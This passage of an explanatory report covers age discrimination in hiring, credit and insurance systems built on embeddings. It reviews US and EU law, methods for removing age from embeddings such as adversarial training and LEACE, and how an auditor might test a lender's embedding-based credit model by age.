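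In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension vested. The US Supreme Court held that acting on length of service is not the same as acting on age, even if the two are correlated. Using pension status as a proxy for age would be different. Correlation alone is therefore not disparate treatment, and an employer that did not know its CV embeddings encoded age would probably not be liable for disparate treatment either.

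Disparate impact suits such a case better. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the software inferred anyone's age. The employer can defend itself by proving that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, as Pospis Law's *EEOC Issues Final Rule on the “Reasonable Factor Other Than Age” Defense* (2012) explains. This standard is easier to meet than the business necessity test for race and sex, but an employer that can't say what the numbers behind a score represent may struggle to show that the score is reasonable.

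The court's order comes from *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known test of how these rules apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. One Workday feature compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting and rates the match from "low" to "strong". In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that they all raised the same central issue, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants.

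Workday then argued that the ADEA lets only employees, not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts covering other parts of the country had ruled against applicants in 2016 and 2019, although Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, treats the point as long settled. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the issue immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the ruling), but a higher court could still overturn her decision later.

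More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its features ever scored most of these applicants, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs have not yet produced the statistical evidence that a disparate impact claim depends on.

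Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This could undermine the claim that the software caused the rejections, but most applications fail anyway, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in such accounts. Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates by age.

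A related claim in the same case does rest on proxies. Lin had dismissed one plaintiff's allegation of discrimination over asthma and past cancer. She let it proceed in June 2026 after the plaintiff connected her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery, according to HR Dive. By analogy, identifying the information that software used to infer age would probably help a plaintiff who alleges age discrimination.

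Applicants can expect little help from the federal government. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its offices to close all investigations of disparate impact charges by 30 September 2025. This did not change the ADEA, and private lawsuits continue. State law may go further. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. That is close to the broadest of the four definitions, but an employer is liable only if its use of the proxy discriminates.

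New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But the audits compare selection rates only by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. They do not cover age, so a tool could pass while rejecting every applicant over 50.

### Credit in the United States

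The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but the regulation that implements it allows some direct use of age. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a lender may include age as a predictive variable in a statistically sound scoring system, provided it does not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value (quoted in BankersOnline's *ECOA Discrimination*). "Elderly" means 62 or older, and lenders may favour elderly applicants.

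This rule is simple to check in a scorecard that awards points for age. An embedding has no single number that represents the applicant's age, so there may be no value to inspect even if the head lowers scores for spending patterns typical of 70-year-olds.

Until 2026, the regulation also recognised an "effects test". A practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it served a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met by less harmful means. The pharmacy head would have been open to challenge, because the budget head predicts default better and turns away fewer older people.

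The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July. Its official interpretation now bars neutral criteria only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by a protected characteristic. Of the four definitions, the CFPB has adopted the one based on intent. A lender that chose the pharmacy head in good faith would probably not violate the federal rule, even after learning that the head refused 80% of older applicants. But continuing to use it with that knowledge might become evidence of intent.

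Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the CFPB bases its reading on the wording of the Act, which lacks the ADEA's language about effects. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for 50 years. NCLC, a consumer law group, has a stake in the dispute because it represents plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced that case on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second suit over the rule.

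It is unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Lenders still have to comply with state law, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

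### European law

The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits age discrimination at work, against young people as well as old. It defines indirect discrimination as a neutral criterion or practice that puts people of a particular age at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. The employer's intent is irrelevant. Claimants may use statistics to establish a disadvantage, and once they have shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

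Using some proxies counts as direct discrimination. In a 2010 Danish case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a law denying severance pay to workers entitled to an old-age pension treated people differently based directly on age, because nobody could qualify for the pension without reaching a certain age. An embedding is unlikely to meet this test, since even one that encodes age well will place some young people among the old. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters less for age than for other attributes, because the directive also lets governments justify some direct differences by age, for example to meet labour market goals.

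The directive doesn't apply to loans. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age. It allows lenders to offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The budget head would probably meet that standard and the pharmacy head probably wouldn't, but courts haven't had time to decide such cases.

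### Insurance and reusable embeddings

Insurers have the most freedom to use age. US states generally require that differences in premiums reflect differences in expected cost, and age usually meets that condition. Federal law lets health insurers in the individual market charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest. EU law has barred insurers from setting premiums by sex since 2012 but has no equivalent rule for age.

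Hawaii is an exception because it forbids motor insurers from basing rates, directly or indirectly, on age or on length of driving experience, an obvious proxy for age. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms protects race, sex, disability and several other characteristics, but not age.

Where an insurer may lawfully use age, including it in the pricing model can reduce the model's reliance on proxies for age, such as pharmacy spending. But the same embedding may also encode attributes the insurer is not allowed to use, and including age doesn't solve that problem. Blier-Wong gives the example of a photograph that an insurer uses to assess roof damage but that also shows expensive cars. He adds that the rules on which information insurers can use may differ between setting premiums and estimating the cost of existing claims. An encoder shared by both tasks can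 therefore pass one model information that is permitted only for the other. He proposes that insurers record, for each use, which embedding they feed in, which attributes a model can infer from it and which restrictions they apply.

Blier-Wong also warns against examining an embedding by itself. Suppose an insurer has 100 students who rent and shop in the daytime, 100 workers who own their homes and shop in the evening, and 100 pensioners who own their homes and shop in the daytime. The embedding reflects shopping hours, and the policy records show who owns a home. Half of the daytime shoppers are pensioners, and so are half of the homeowners. But every homeowner who shops in the daytime is a pensioner, so the embedding and the records together identify the pensioners, which neither can do alone. Blier-Wong recommends comparing how well a model predicts a protected attribute such as age from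 the ordinary variables, from the embedding and from both together.

When an insurer computes an embedding from variables it already holds, the embedding may make the age information in those variables easier for a simple pricing model to use. Removing the whole embedding and seeing whether prices change is not enough to show whether the model uses age, because this also removes information about roof condition and location.

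## Can age be removed from an embedding, and at what cost?

An insurer that drops a whole embedding to remove its age signal also loses its information about roofs and locations. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), which started the field now called fair representation learning, Zemel, Wu and colleagues proposed a more selective method. Their encoder describes each person by how closely they resemble each of a few prototypes. They train the encoder to preserve the original record and predict the task outcome, while giving both groups the same average resemblance to every prototype. Anyone can then build a head on the resulting representation.

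Later researchers have mostly hidden attributes in other ways. Some train the encoder against a second network that predicts the attribute. Others leave the encoder unchanged and apply a linear formula such as LEACE to its embeddings. Still others train an encoder to keep the attribute in a separate part of the embedding that the head doesn't use.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict age from the embedding. Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to make the adversary's job easier. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks flips the sign of that adjustment, so each training step changes the encoder in proportion to

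−(gradient of the task loss) + λ × (gradient of the adversary's loss)

The first term improves predictions for the task, and the second makes age harder to predict. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much task performance to give up. The adversary keeps learning throughout training, but its failure to predict age is weak evidence that age has been removed, because a newly trained network may still succeed. A fair test therefore freezes the encoder and trains a new probe to predict age.

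Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues ran that test on a recommender system in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024), treating age as a number of years instead of a set of bands. On MovieLens 1M, a newly trained neural network predicted users' ages with an average error of 8.7 years before the removal and 10.3 years after it. Guessing the mean would give an error of about 10 years, so hardly any usable age signal remained. A standard score for recommendation quality fell only from 62.7 to 62.5 out of 100. On data from the music service Last.fm, the error rose only from 5.1 to 5.3 years, probably because those embeddings contained little information about age in the first place.

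Film ratings encode age weakly, so removing it should sacrifice little other information. CT scans are a harder case. Zheng and colleagues compressed Google's CT embeddings from 1,408 numbers to 500 while training against adversaries that tried to predict age and sex. This raised the error in predicted age to about the level of guessing.

| Numbers in the new embedding | Error in age (years) | AUC, sex | AUC, lung cancer within 1 year | AUC, lung cancer within 2 years |
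|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.28 | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| 100 | 4.30 | 0.581 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| 300 | 4.18 | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| 500 | 4.17 | 0.669 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| 700 | 4.05 | 0.691 | 0.952 | 0.887 |

Sex is almost impossible to predict from the smallest embedding, but that embedding is also nearly useless for predicting cancer. Larger embeddings predict cancer much better and sex somewhat better. Age is nearly impossible to predict at any size, so much of the lost cancer signal may be due to compression. Compressing the embeddings to the same sizes without an adversary would show how much of the loss compression causes.

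Zheng and colleagues conclude that the removal did not harm cancer prediction, partly because accuracy stayed at 98.6% for cancer within a year. That figure is weak evidence, because cancer was so rare that always predicting "no cancer" would probably be about as accurate. They also used only linear probes, so a neural network might still be able to predict age from the new embeddings.

Another experiment tested sabotage of the training data. If someone corrupts the cancer labels of male patients, a head that can recognise men will learn to miss cancer in men only. With the original embeddings, the gap between the sexes in the share of cancers detected rose almost to its maximum. With the altered embeddings, it never exceeded 0.046 when men's labels were corrupted. But a small gap doesn't mean the head still worked, because a head that can't tell the sexes apart may learn from the false labels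 to miss cancer in both.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, adapted the method to a model whose developers don't know which attribute users will need to hide. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables in advance, then predicts missing values in a new table from example rows, without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained theirs on 300,000 synthetic tables and picked a random column to hide in each. A bank can therefore mark age as sensitive in its own table and get embeddings that suppress it.

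Decision trees trained to predict sex, race or age from Alabama income data had an average AUC of 0.783 on the raw columns and 0.542 on the embeddings with the largest λ. Decision trees can find nonlinear patterns, so this is better evidence of removal than a linear probe would give. Across 120 tasks based on US census surveys, the model with the largest λ was considerably less accurate than a leading model with no fairness training (68.8% compared with 77.0%), but its average gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions was smaller (5.9 percentage points compared with 12.1). A much smaller λ gave 72.9% accuracy and a gap of 7.7 points.

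The method did less well when the attribute was age, split at 25. In Alabama, conventional models trained with a fairness constraint for the particular task offered a better balance between accuracy and equal error rates.

Adversarial training also has to start again whenever the list of attributes changes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) add in *LEGO* that several adversaries may pull an encoder in conflicting directions. They instead make one copy of the user embeddings for each attribute, remove that attribute from the copy, and blend the copies with weights chosen to keep all the attributes hidden. A new privacy request then requires one more copy and new weights. They also point out that a platform can't remove an inferred attribute by deleting data and retraining, because there is no age field to delete if users never stated their ages.

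### Giving the attribute a place of its own

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide the embedding's coordinates into a "Fair Space", which the head reads, and a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. During training, the method calculates for each coordinate

V(attribute) / (V(attribute) + V(task))

where V(attribute) is how much the coordinate varies among people with the same attribute, and V(task) is how much it varies among people with the same task label. Suppose a coordinate has a V(attribute) of 80 and a V(task) of 20. People with the same task label have similar values on it, while people of the same sex do not, so it mainly reflects the task. Its ratio is 0.8, and coordinates above 0.5 go to the Fair Space. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute, and rewards such dependence in the Sensitive Space.

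Shkabrii and colleagues applied this to photographs of celebrities, using embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. A linear probe identified sex from the full embedding with 99% accuracy. From the Fair Space, its accuracy was 50 to 64%, depending on the task, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network still identified sex from the Fair Space with 89 to 97% accuracy. With another encoder, trained as part of the method, even the linear probe reached 88% on the Fair Space.

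The split can reduce disparity even though the attribute remains recoverable, because a linear head can't use most of the information about the attribute that a neural network can extract. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the gap between men and women in positive predictions fell from 53 to 18 percentage points with a linear head and from 54 to 23 with a nonlinear head.

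Age appears as a protected attribute only in combination with sex, in a dataset of criminal defendants divided into four groups by sex and whether they were over 25. A linear probe on the Fair Space identified the group no better than the 25% expected from guessing. A neural network reached 35%, compared with 49% on ordinary embeddings.

Removing an attribute lowers performance more when the attribute is more strongly associated with the task. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled the photographs to vary the gap between the shares of men and women who smiled. The method lowered average precision, a performance measure from 0 to 100, by 0.9 when the gap was 5 percentage points and by 6.7 when it was 45.

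A theorem by Zhao and Gordon, which the paper cites, explains why some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If the gap between two groups' true rates is larger than the gap between their predicted rates, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the two gaps. Annotators labeled one sex attractive 40 percentage points more often than the other, and the predicted rates differed by 18.3 points. The error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 21.7%, however good the model is.

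### Why an embedding can't hide age in both senses

Suppose a hospital wants to share X-ray embeddings so that others can detect enlarged hearts, but without revealing patients' ages. It wants to prevent a probe from predicting age both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. Being able to predict age among patients with the same diagnosis is called conditional leakage, which He et al. distinguish from what the diagnosis itself reveals. If enlarged hearts are more common in old age, anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a better guess at the patient's age, even without the embedding.

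He and colleagues prove that if age and diagnosis are associated, an embedding that hides age from linear probes in both senses must also lose its linear signal about the diagnosis. The proof uses only averages, because a linear probe can do no better than guessing between two age groups if and only if every linear score has the same average in both groups.

Let s be any linear score calculated from the embedding. Let π₁ be the share of older patients with an enlarged heart and π₀ the share of younger ones. If the embedding hides age among patients with the same diagnosis, the average of s depends only on the diagnosis. Call it g₁ for patients with an enlarged heart and g₀ for the rest. The average in each age group is then a weighted average of these two numbers:

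older patients: π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀

younger patients: π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Hiding age across all patients requires this difference to be zero. Since enlarged hearts are more common in one group, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average for patients with and without an enlarged heart. This holds for every linear score, so no linear head can detect the condition.

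In a hypothetical example, 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have an enlarged heart. The table shows average scores before erasure and two ways to make the two age groups' averages equal.

| | Before | Subtract 3 from all older patients' scores | Divide all older patients' scores by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, enlarged heart | 10 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Older, normal heart | 0 | −3 | 0 |
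| Younger, enlarged heart | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Younger, normal heart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, older | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, younger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the erasure, the score predicts age across all patients but not among those with the same diagnosis. Both remedies reverse this, so the score predicts age only among patients with the same diagnosis. After the subtraction, a patient with a normal heart and a score near −3 is probably old, as is a patient with an enlarged heart and a score near 2.5 after the division.

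The subtraction also makes some patients harder to diagnose. Suppose the two age groups are equally large and scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 5. Before the subtraction, a patient with an enlarged heart scores higher than one with a normal heart 92% of the time, whatever their ages. Afterwards, an older patient with an enlarged heart scores higher than a younger patient with a normal one only 84% of the time. For a younger patient with an enlarged heart and an older patient with a normal one, the figure rises to 97%, but such pairs are much rarer, so overall AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

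The argument extends to age in years. If a score has no linear relationship with age among patients with the same diagnosis, its covariance with age across all patients is

q(1 − q)(g₁ − g₀)(ā₁ − ā₀)

where q is the share of patients with an enlarged heart, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the mean ages of patients with and without one. This can be zero only if the mean ages are equal or the score is useless for the diagnosis. Nonlinear methods don't avoid the conflict either. He and colleagues show that an embedding with no information at all about a two-valued attribute can't support any informative score that is independent of the attribute within each diagnosis. For decisions, this is the known conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates.

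Even if an attribute is unrelated to the diagnosis, hiding it overall doesn't guarantee that it is hidden among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose the attribute and the diagnosis are independent coin flips, and the embedding records only whether they match. Nobody could predict the attribute from the embedding alone better than chance, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work it out with certainty.

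### What linear erasure left in faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested how much attribute information survives LEACE in embeddings from four encoders, using about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels. They chose 85 pairs of labels, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. The hidden attribute was related to age in only one pair, which had "Young" as the attribute and heavy make-up as the task.

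After erasure, linear probes for the hidden attribute were close to chance on new people, with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among people with the same task label, the best attackers' advantage over guessing was still 92 to 97% of what it had been on the original embeddings. Linear erasure therefore left nearly all the information recoverable by a neural network.

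The X-ray test is closer to a real release of medical data. It uses 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. The two are very strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO. The task-conditional eraser in the last column is He and colleagues' own method.

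| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Finding the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding the tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

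LEACE greatly weakened the linear head but barely affected the neural network. About 73% of the linear head's drop in performance came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one, as expected from the argument about averages. Before the erasure, the head detected treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a clue. Afterwards, the treated ones were much harder to detect. Detection of untreated ones also got worse, with the AUC falling from 0.886 to 0.808 against images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung.

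A common check, comparing an attacker's AUC using the embedding with the AUC using only the diagnosis, would have missed the remaining leakage. The diagnosis alone predicts who has a tube with an AUC of 0.886, or roughly (1 + 0.77) / 2, where 0.77 is the difference between 88% and 11%. After LEACE, an attacker with only the embedding scored lower, at 0.804, so the embedding seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis could distinguish patients with tubes from others with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771.

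### Erasing the attribute within each diagnosis

LEACE compares the average embedding of everyone who has the attribute with the average of everyone who doesn't, and removes the difference. Part of that difference exists only because the diagnosis is more common in one group, so removing it damages the diagnostic signal. The task-conditional eraser makes the comparison separately among patients with and without the diagnosis, then removes the two resulting directions. It would leave the original scores in the invented heart case alone, because the average score among patients with the same diagnosis is already equal at both ages.

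Fitting the eraser requires both labels for a sample of patients, but it can then be applied to other patients without either label. On the chest X-rays, it avoided about three quarters of the linear head's loss, while conditional leakage stayed about the same as with LEACE. Neural networks could still detect the tube, and linear attackers did slightly better than after LEACE. The eraser had to estimate one of its two directions from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

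The eraser's benefit depends on a strong association. In the third of celebrity pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that linear heads had in comparing people with and without the attribute. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. He and colleagues had decided in advance to test the average benefit over all 85 pairs, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

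### Should an embedding hide age at all?

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) reject the goal of removing demographic information from embeddings. They accept that hiding a demographic attribute completely forces every head that reads only the embedding to satisfy demographic parity, and that hiding it within each diagnosis gives equal error rates. But these also force the groups' risk scores to have the same distribution, overall and within each diagnosis respectively, which can erase real medical differences. A developer who wants equal error rates can require them directly, without this stronger constraint.

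Suppose 2% of 50-year-olds and 10% of 80-year-olds will break a hip within some period, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. If the embedding contains no information about age, a prediction head that is correct on average will predict a mean risk of 6% for both groups. This overestimates the risk for younger patients and underestimates it for older ones, who may then miss preventive treatment even though removing age was meant to protect them.

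Petersen and colleagues also argue that a model may have to treat groups differently to produce an invariant embedding, and they conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Residualization treats groups differently explicitly, since it gives different embeddings to two patients with identical scans but different ages. The tests on hospital X-rays support the conclusion that invariance is not sufficient. Removing age did not narrow the AUC gaps between age groups in Kim and colleagues' tests, and it reversed the underdiagnosis gap for the oldest patients in Askari and Golnari's.

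A clinic can sometimes remove age from the embedding and still use it by giving the head the patient's recorded age as a separate input. After residualization, a linear head loses no information, because the original embedding equals the altered one plus a known multiple of age. An auditor can then read the head's reliance on age from the weight on that input. Adding recorded age doesn't fully make up for what LEACE removes, because LEACE removes more than age.

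The case for removing age is stronger when the owner of an embedding can't control its use. A hospital that publishes embeddings doesn't know who will train heads on them, for what purpose, or whether anyone will check the results by age. Zheng et al. therefore want a method that works without access to the encoder or knowledge of the later task. He et al. argue, on privacy grounds, that recipients should be able to infer only what their authorised task requires. There is also some evidence that hiding demographics helps when data change. Yang, Zhang et al. found in 2024 that the networks that encoded demographics least had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals.

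However, the proof implies that a hospital can hide age within each diagnosis only after deciding which diagnosis matters. An eraser fitted for collapsed lungs guarantees nothing among patients with enlarged hearts, and erasing age across all patients worsens linear heads' predictions of every condition that becomes more common with age. The guarantees also don't apply to neural networks, which any recipient can train to predict age. He and his colleagues suggest access restrictions and data use agreements where such attacks are a concern. If recipients need only one prediction, the hospital could run the head itself and send them the result, which reveals far less about a patient than an embedding of several hundred numbers.

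## How should an auditor test a system built on embeddings?

Whether an embedding encodes age doesn't determine whether the decisions based on it are fair. An auditor therefore has to test the encoder and a particular head together, on the people the system makes decisions about. It is better to start with the decisions and work back to the embedding than to start with a probe, which will nearly always find age but doesn't measure harm.

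A hypothetical lender uses an encoder to turn a year of card payments into 64 numbers. A linear head predicts default from these numbers, and the lender plans to approve applicants with a low predicted risk. It tests the head on 10,000 past applicants whose ages it knows. It lent to all of them without using any score, so it also knows who repaid.

### Fix the decision and the harm

The auditor begins by writing down which decision to test, who is subject to it and what counts as harm. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes allocation harms, in which a system withholds an opportunity from some group, from quality-of-service harms, in which it works less well for that group. A refused loan is an allocation harm, while a fraud filter causes a quality-of-service harm if it blocks older customers' genuine payments more often than other customers'.

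Here the auditor chooses to measure refusals, especially of people who would have repaid, and decides that a gap of more than 5 percentage points between applicants aged 60 or over and younger ones needs an explanation. Making these choices in advance stops anyone from picking the measure that makes the lender look best, but the chosen measure could still be the wrong one. For example, an audit of refusals would miss a lender that approved all ages equally but charged older borrowers more interest.

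### Measure disparity by age

| Age | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| 30–39 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 72% |
| 40–49 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| 50–59 | 1,600 | 1,120 | 70% |
| 60–69 | 1,500 | 990 | 66% |
| 70–79 | 750 | 390 | 52% |
| 80 and over | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The head approves 60% of the 2,400 older applicants and 70% of the 7,600 younger ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Differences in repayment explain little of the gap, since 87.5% of the older group and 90% of the younger group repaid. Among people who repaid, the head approves 65% of the older applicants and 75% of the younger ones. Among people who defaulted, it approves 25% of both groups. It would wrongly refuse 735 older applicants, 210 more than if it approved 75% of the older people who repaid.

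These figures establish a disparity but not its cause. The head might use age, or the encoder might represent older people's finances badly.

### Bands, curves and small groups

If the auditor had split applicants at 40, the gap would have almost disappeared. The head approves 67.5% of applicants under 40 and 67.7% of those 40 and over, because low rates among people in their twenties balance low rates among the oldest. The synthetic Mastercard data recorded age only as under or over 40, so no audit of those data could find such a pattern.

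Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, criticise the habit of turning age into categories and review measures that avoid it. One of them, generalised demographic parity, compares the average prediction at each age with the overall average. A simple version is

Σ (share of applicants at age a) × |approval rate at age a − overall approval rate|

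If we use the table's decades in place of single years, this comes to 5.9 points. An ordinary correlation between age and approval would be only about −0.05, because the approval rate rises with age and then falls. Applicants over 80 have an approval rate 28 points below average, but there are so few of them that they contribute only 0.4 of the 5.9 points. A curve of approval rates by age, with its margin of error, is therefore more informative than any single number. The auditor may still need age bands where the law sets an age limit.

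The rate for the over-80s has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only 15 of them, which would widen the margin to 25 points. Merging them with people in their sixties narrows the margin but hides any problem specific to their age group. The auditor can instead sample more of the oldest applicants, combine several years of data or fit a smooth curve that also uses data from neighbouring ages.

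An age gap can also differ by sex or race. Suppose half the applicants in each age group are women, and the head approves 66% of older men, 54% of older women and 70% of younger people of either sex. Older women are then 16 points behind younger people, but a check by age alone shows a gap of 10 points and a check by sex alone shows 3. Testing every combination isn't practical. Seven age bands, two sexes and four racial groups make 56 groups, and the eight for people over 80 average 19 people each. Even if the head treated everyone alike, about three of the 56 would look different at the usual 5% significance level. Choosing a few combinations in advance is safer.

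### Measure encoding against a baseline

The auditor next trains probes on some applicants and tests them on the others. A linear probe identifies people aged 60 or over with an AUC of 0.90, and a neural network does so with an AUC of 0.93. Across 1,000 random shuffles of the ages, the highest AUC is 0.54. Simple spending totals do nearly as well as the probes, with an AUC of 0.86, as they did for the Russian bank's clients.

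This step shows that a head could use age. A low score would show only that these probes, with this much data, did not detect age.

### Test use by removing age

To find out whether the head uses age, the auditor erases the linear age signal with LEACE and compares the result with that of erasing random directions. The table gives the results with the cut-off adjusted so that the lender still approves 6,760 people.

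| | Approved, 60 and over | Approved, under 60 | Gap (points) | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 | 265 |
| Random directions erased, same head | 59.9% | 70.0% | 10.1 | 267 |
| Age erased, same head | 64.5% | 68.6% | 4.1 | 297 |
| Age erased, head refitted | 62.7% | 69.2% | 6.5 | 270 |

About 6 points of the 10-point gap depended on the signal that LEACE removed, but some of the gap returns when the lender refits the head. The refitted head should use the same settings as the original, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues, because otherwise a change in settings could look like an effect of removing age.

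The gap alone is not enough to judge the change. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an overall fairness score can improve because a model has become worse for everyone, and that auditors can mistake random variation between training runs for a real effect. Here, older applicants gain, younger ones lose slightly, and defaults rise by 32 with the original head. Repeating the refit with different random seeds would show how much the 6.5 points vary.

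The test can't separate age from the tight budgets that often go with it, or rule out nonlinear use by a more complex head.

### Repeat within each outcome

The auditor now checks for conditional leakage, which Cajas and colleagues write as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where I stands for mutual information, E for the embedding, A for the attribute and Y for the outcome. To do this, the auditor runs the probe separately on people who repaid and people who defaulted. The neural network's AUC is 0.93 for the first group and 0.92 for the other. Repayment by itself would give only 0.51, so nearly all the age signal goes beyond what the outcome reveals. If 60% of older applicants and 90% of younger ones had repaid, the outcome alone would give 0.65.

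The auditor also repeats the removal test separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. With the original head, erasing age reduces the approval gap from 10 points to 3 among people who repaid. Among people who defaulted, it increases the gap from zero to 3 points, but only 300 older applicants defaulted, and the margin of error is about 6 points. Like equal error rates, this comparison assumes that the record of defaults is accurate.

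### Repeat for each new head and population

The lender now builds a second head on the same embeddings to choose which customers see a savings account offer. The probe's results don't change, because the embeddings and the people are the same. But this head selects 30% of each age group, and erasing age doesn't change its choices.

Next the lender buys a regional bank where many older customers pay in cash. Their card histories are short, so the encoder has little data on them. The original credit head approves 68% of younger applicants there and 50% of older ones. The gap has grown from 10 points to 18, even though the encoder and the head haven't changed.

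No one can therefore certify an encoder as fair for every use, because that would have to cover heads nobody has built and populations nobody has tested. Even on the same data, measuring how much the heads use race doesn't replace measuring the gap in performance between racial groups. In Kim and colleagues' X-ray tests, the encoder DINOv2-base tied for the highest use of race but had the smallest gap in AUC between racial groups, at 0.056. XRV-DenseNet-nih, whose heads used race least, had one of the largest gaps, at 0.083.

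A supplier can still save its customers work by reporting the ages of the people in its training data, how well simple heads perform at each age on several tasks, and how accurately linear and nonlinear probes predict age at the layer customers will use. It should also disclose whether age influenced the inputs or the choice of encoder, as it did for Apple's behavioural encoder. Blier-Wong advises insurers to keep the source, model version and validation results so they can trace a changed estimate to a changed input. He adds that hardware and batching can alter an embedding even when the encoder stays the same. If the supplier updates the encoder, the customer has to test its heads again.

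### Audits with estimated ages

Banks usually hold dates of birth because they have to verify customers' identities, but an employer or a website may not know people's ages. US lenders have a similar problem with race, because they can't require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state it. Regulators have estimated race from surnames and addresses, and used this method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigates why such estimates often exaggerate disparities.

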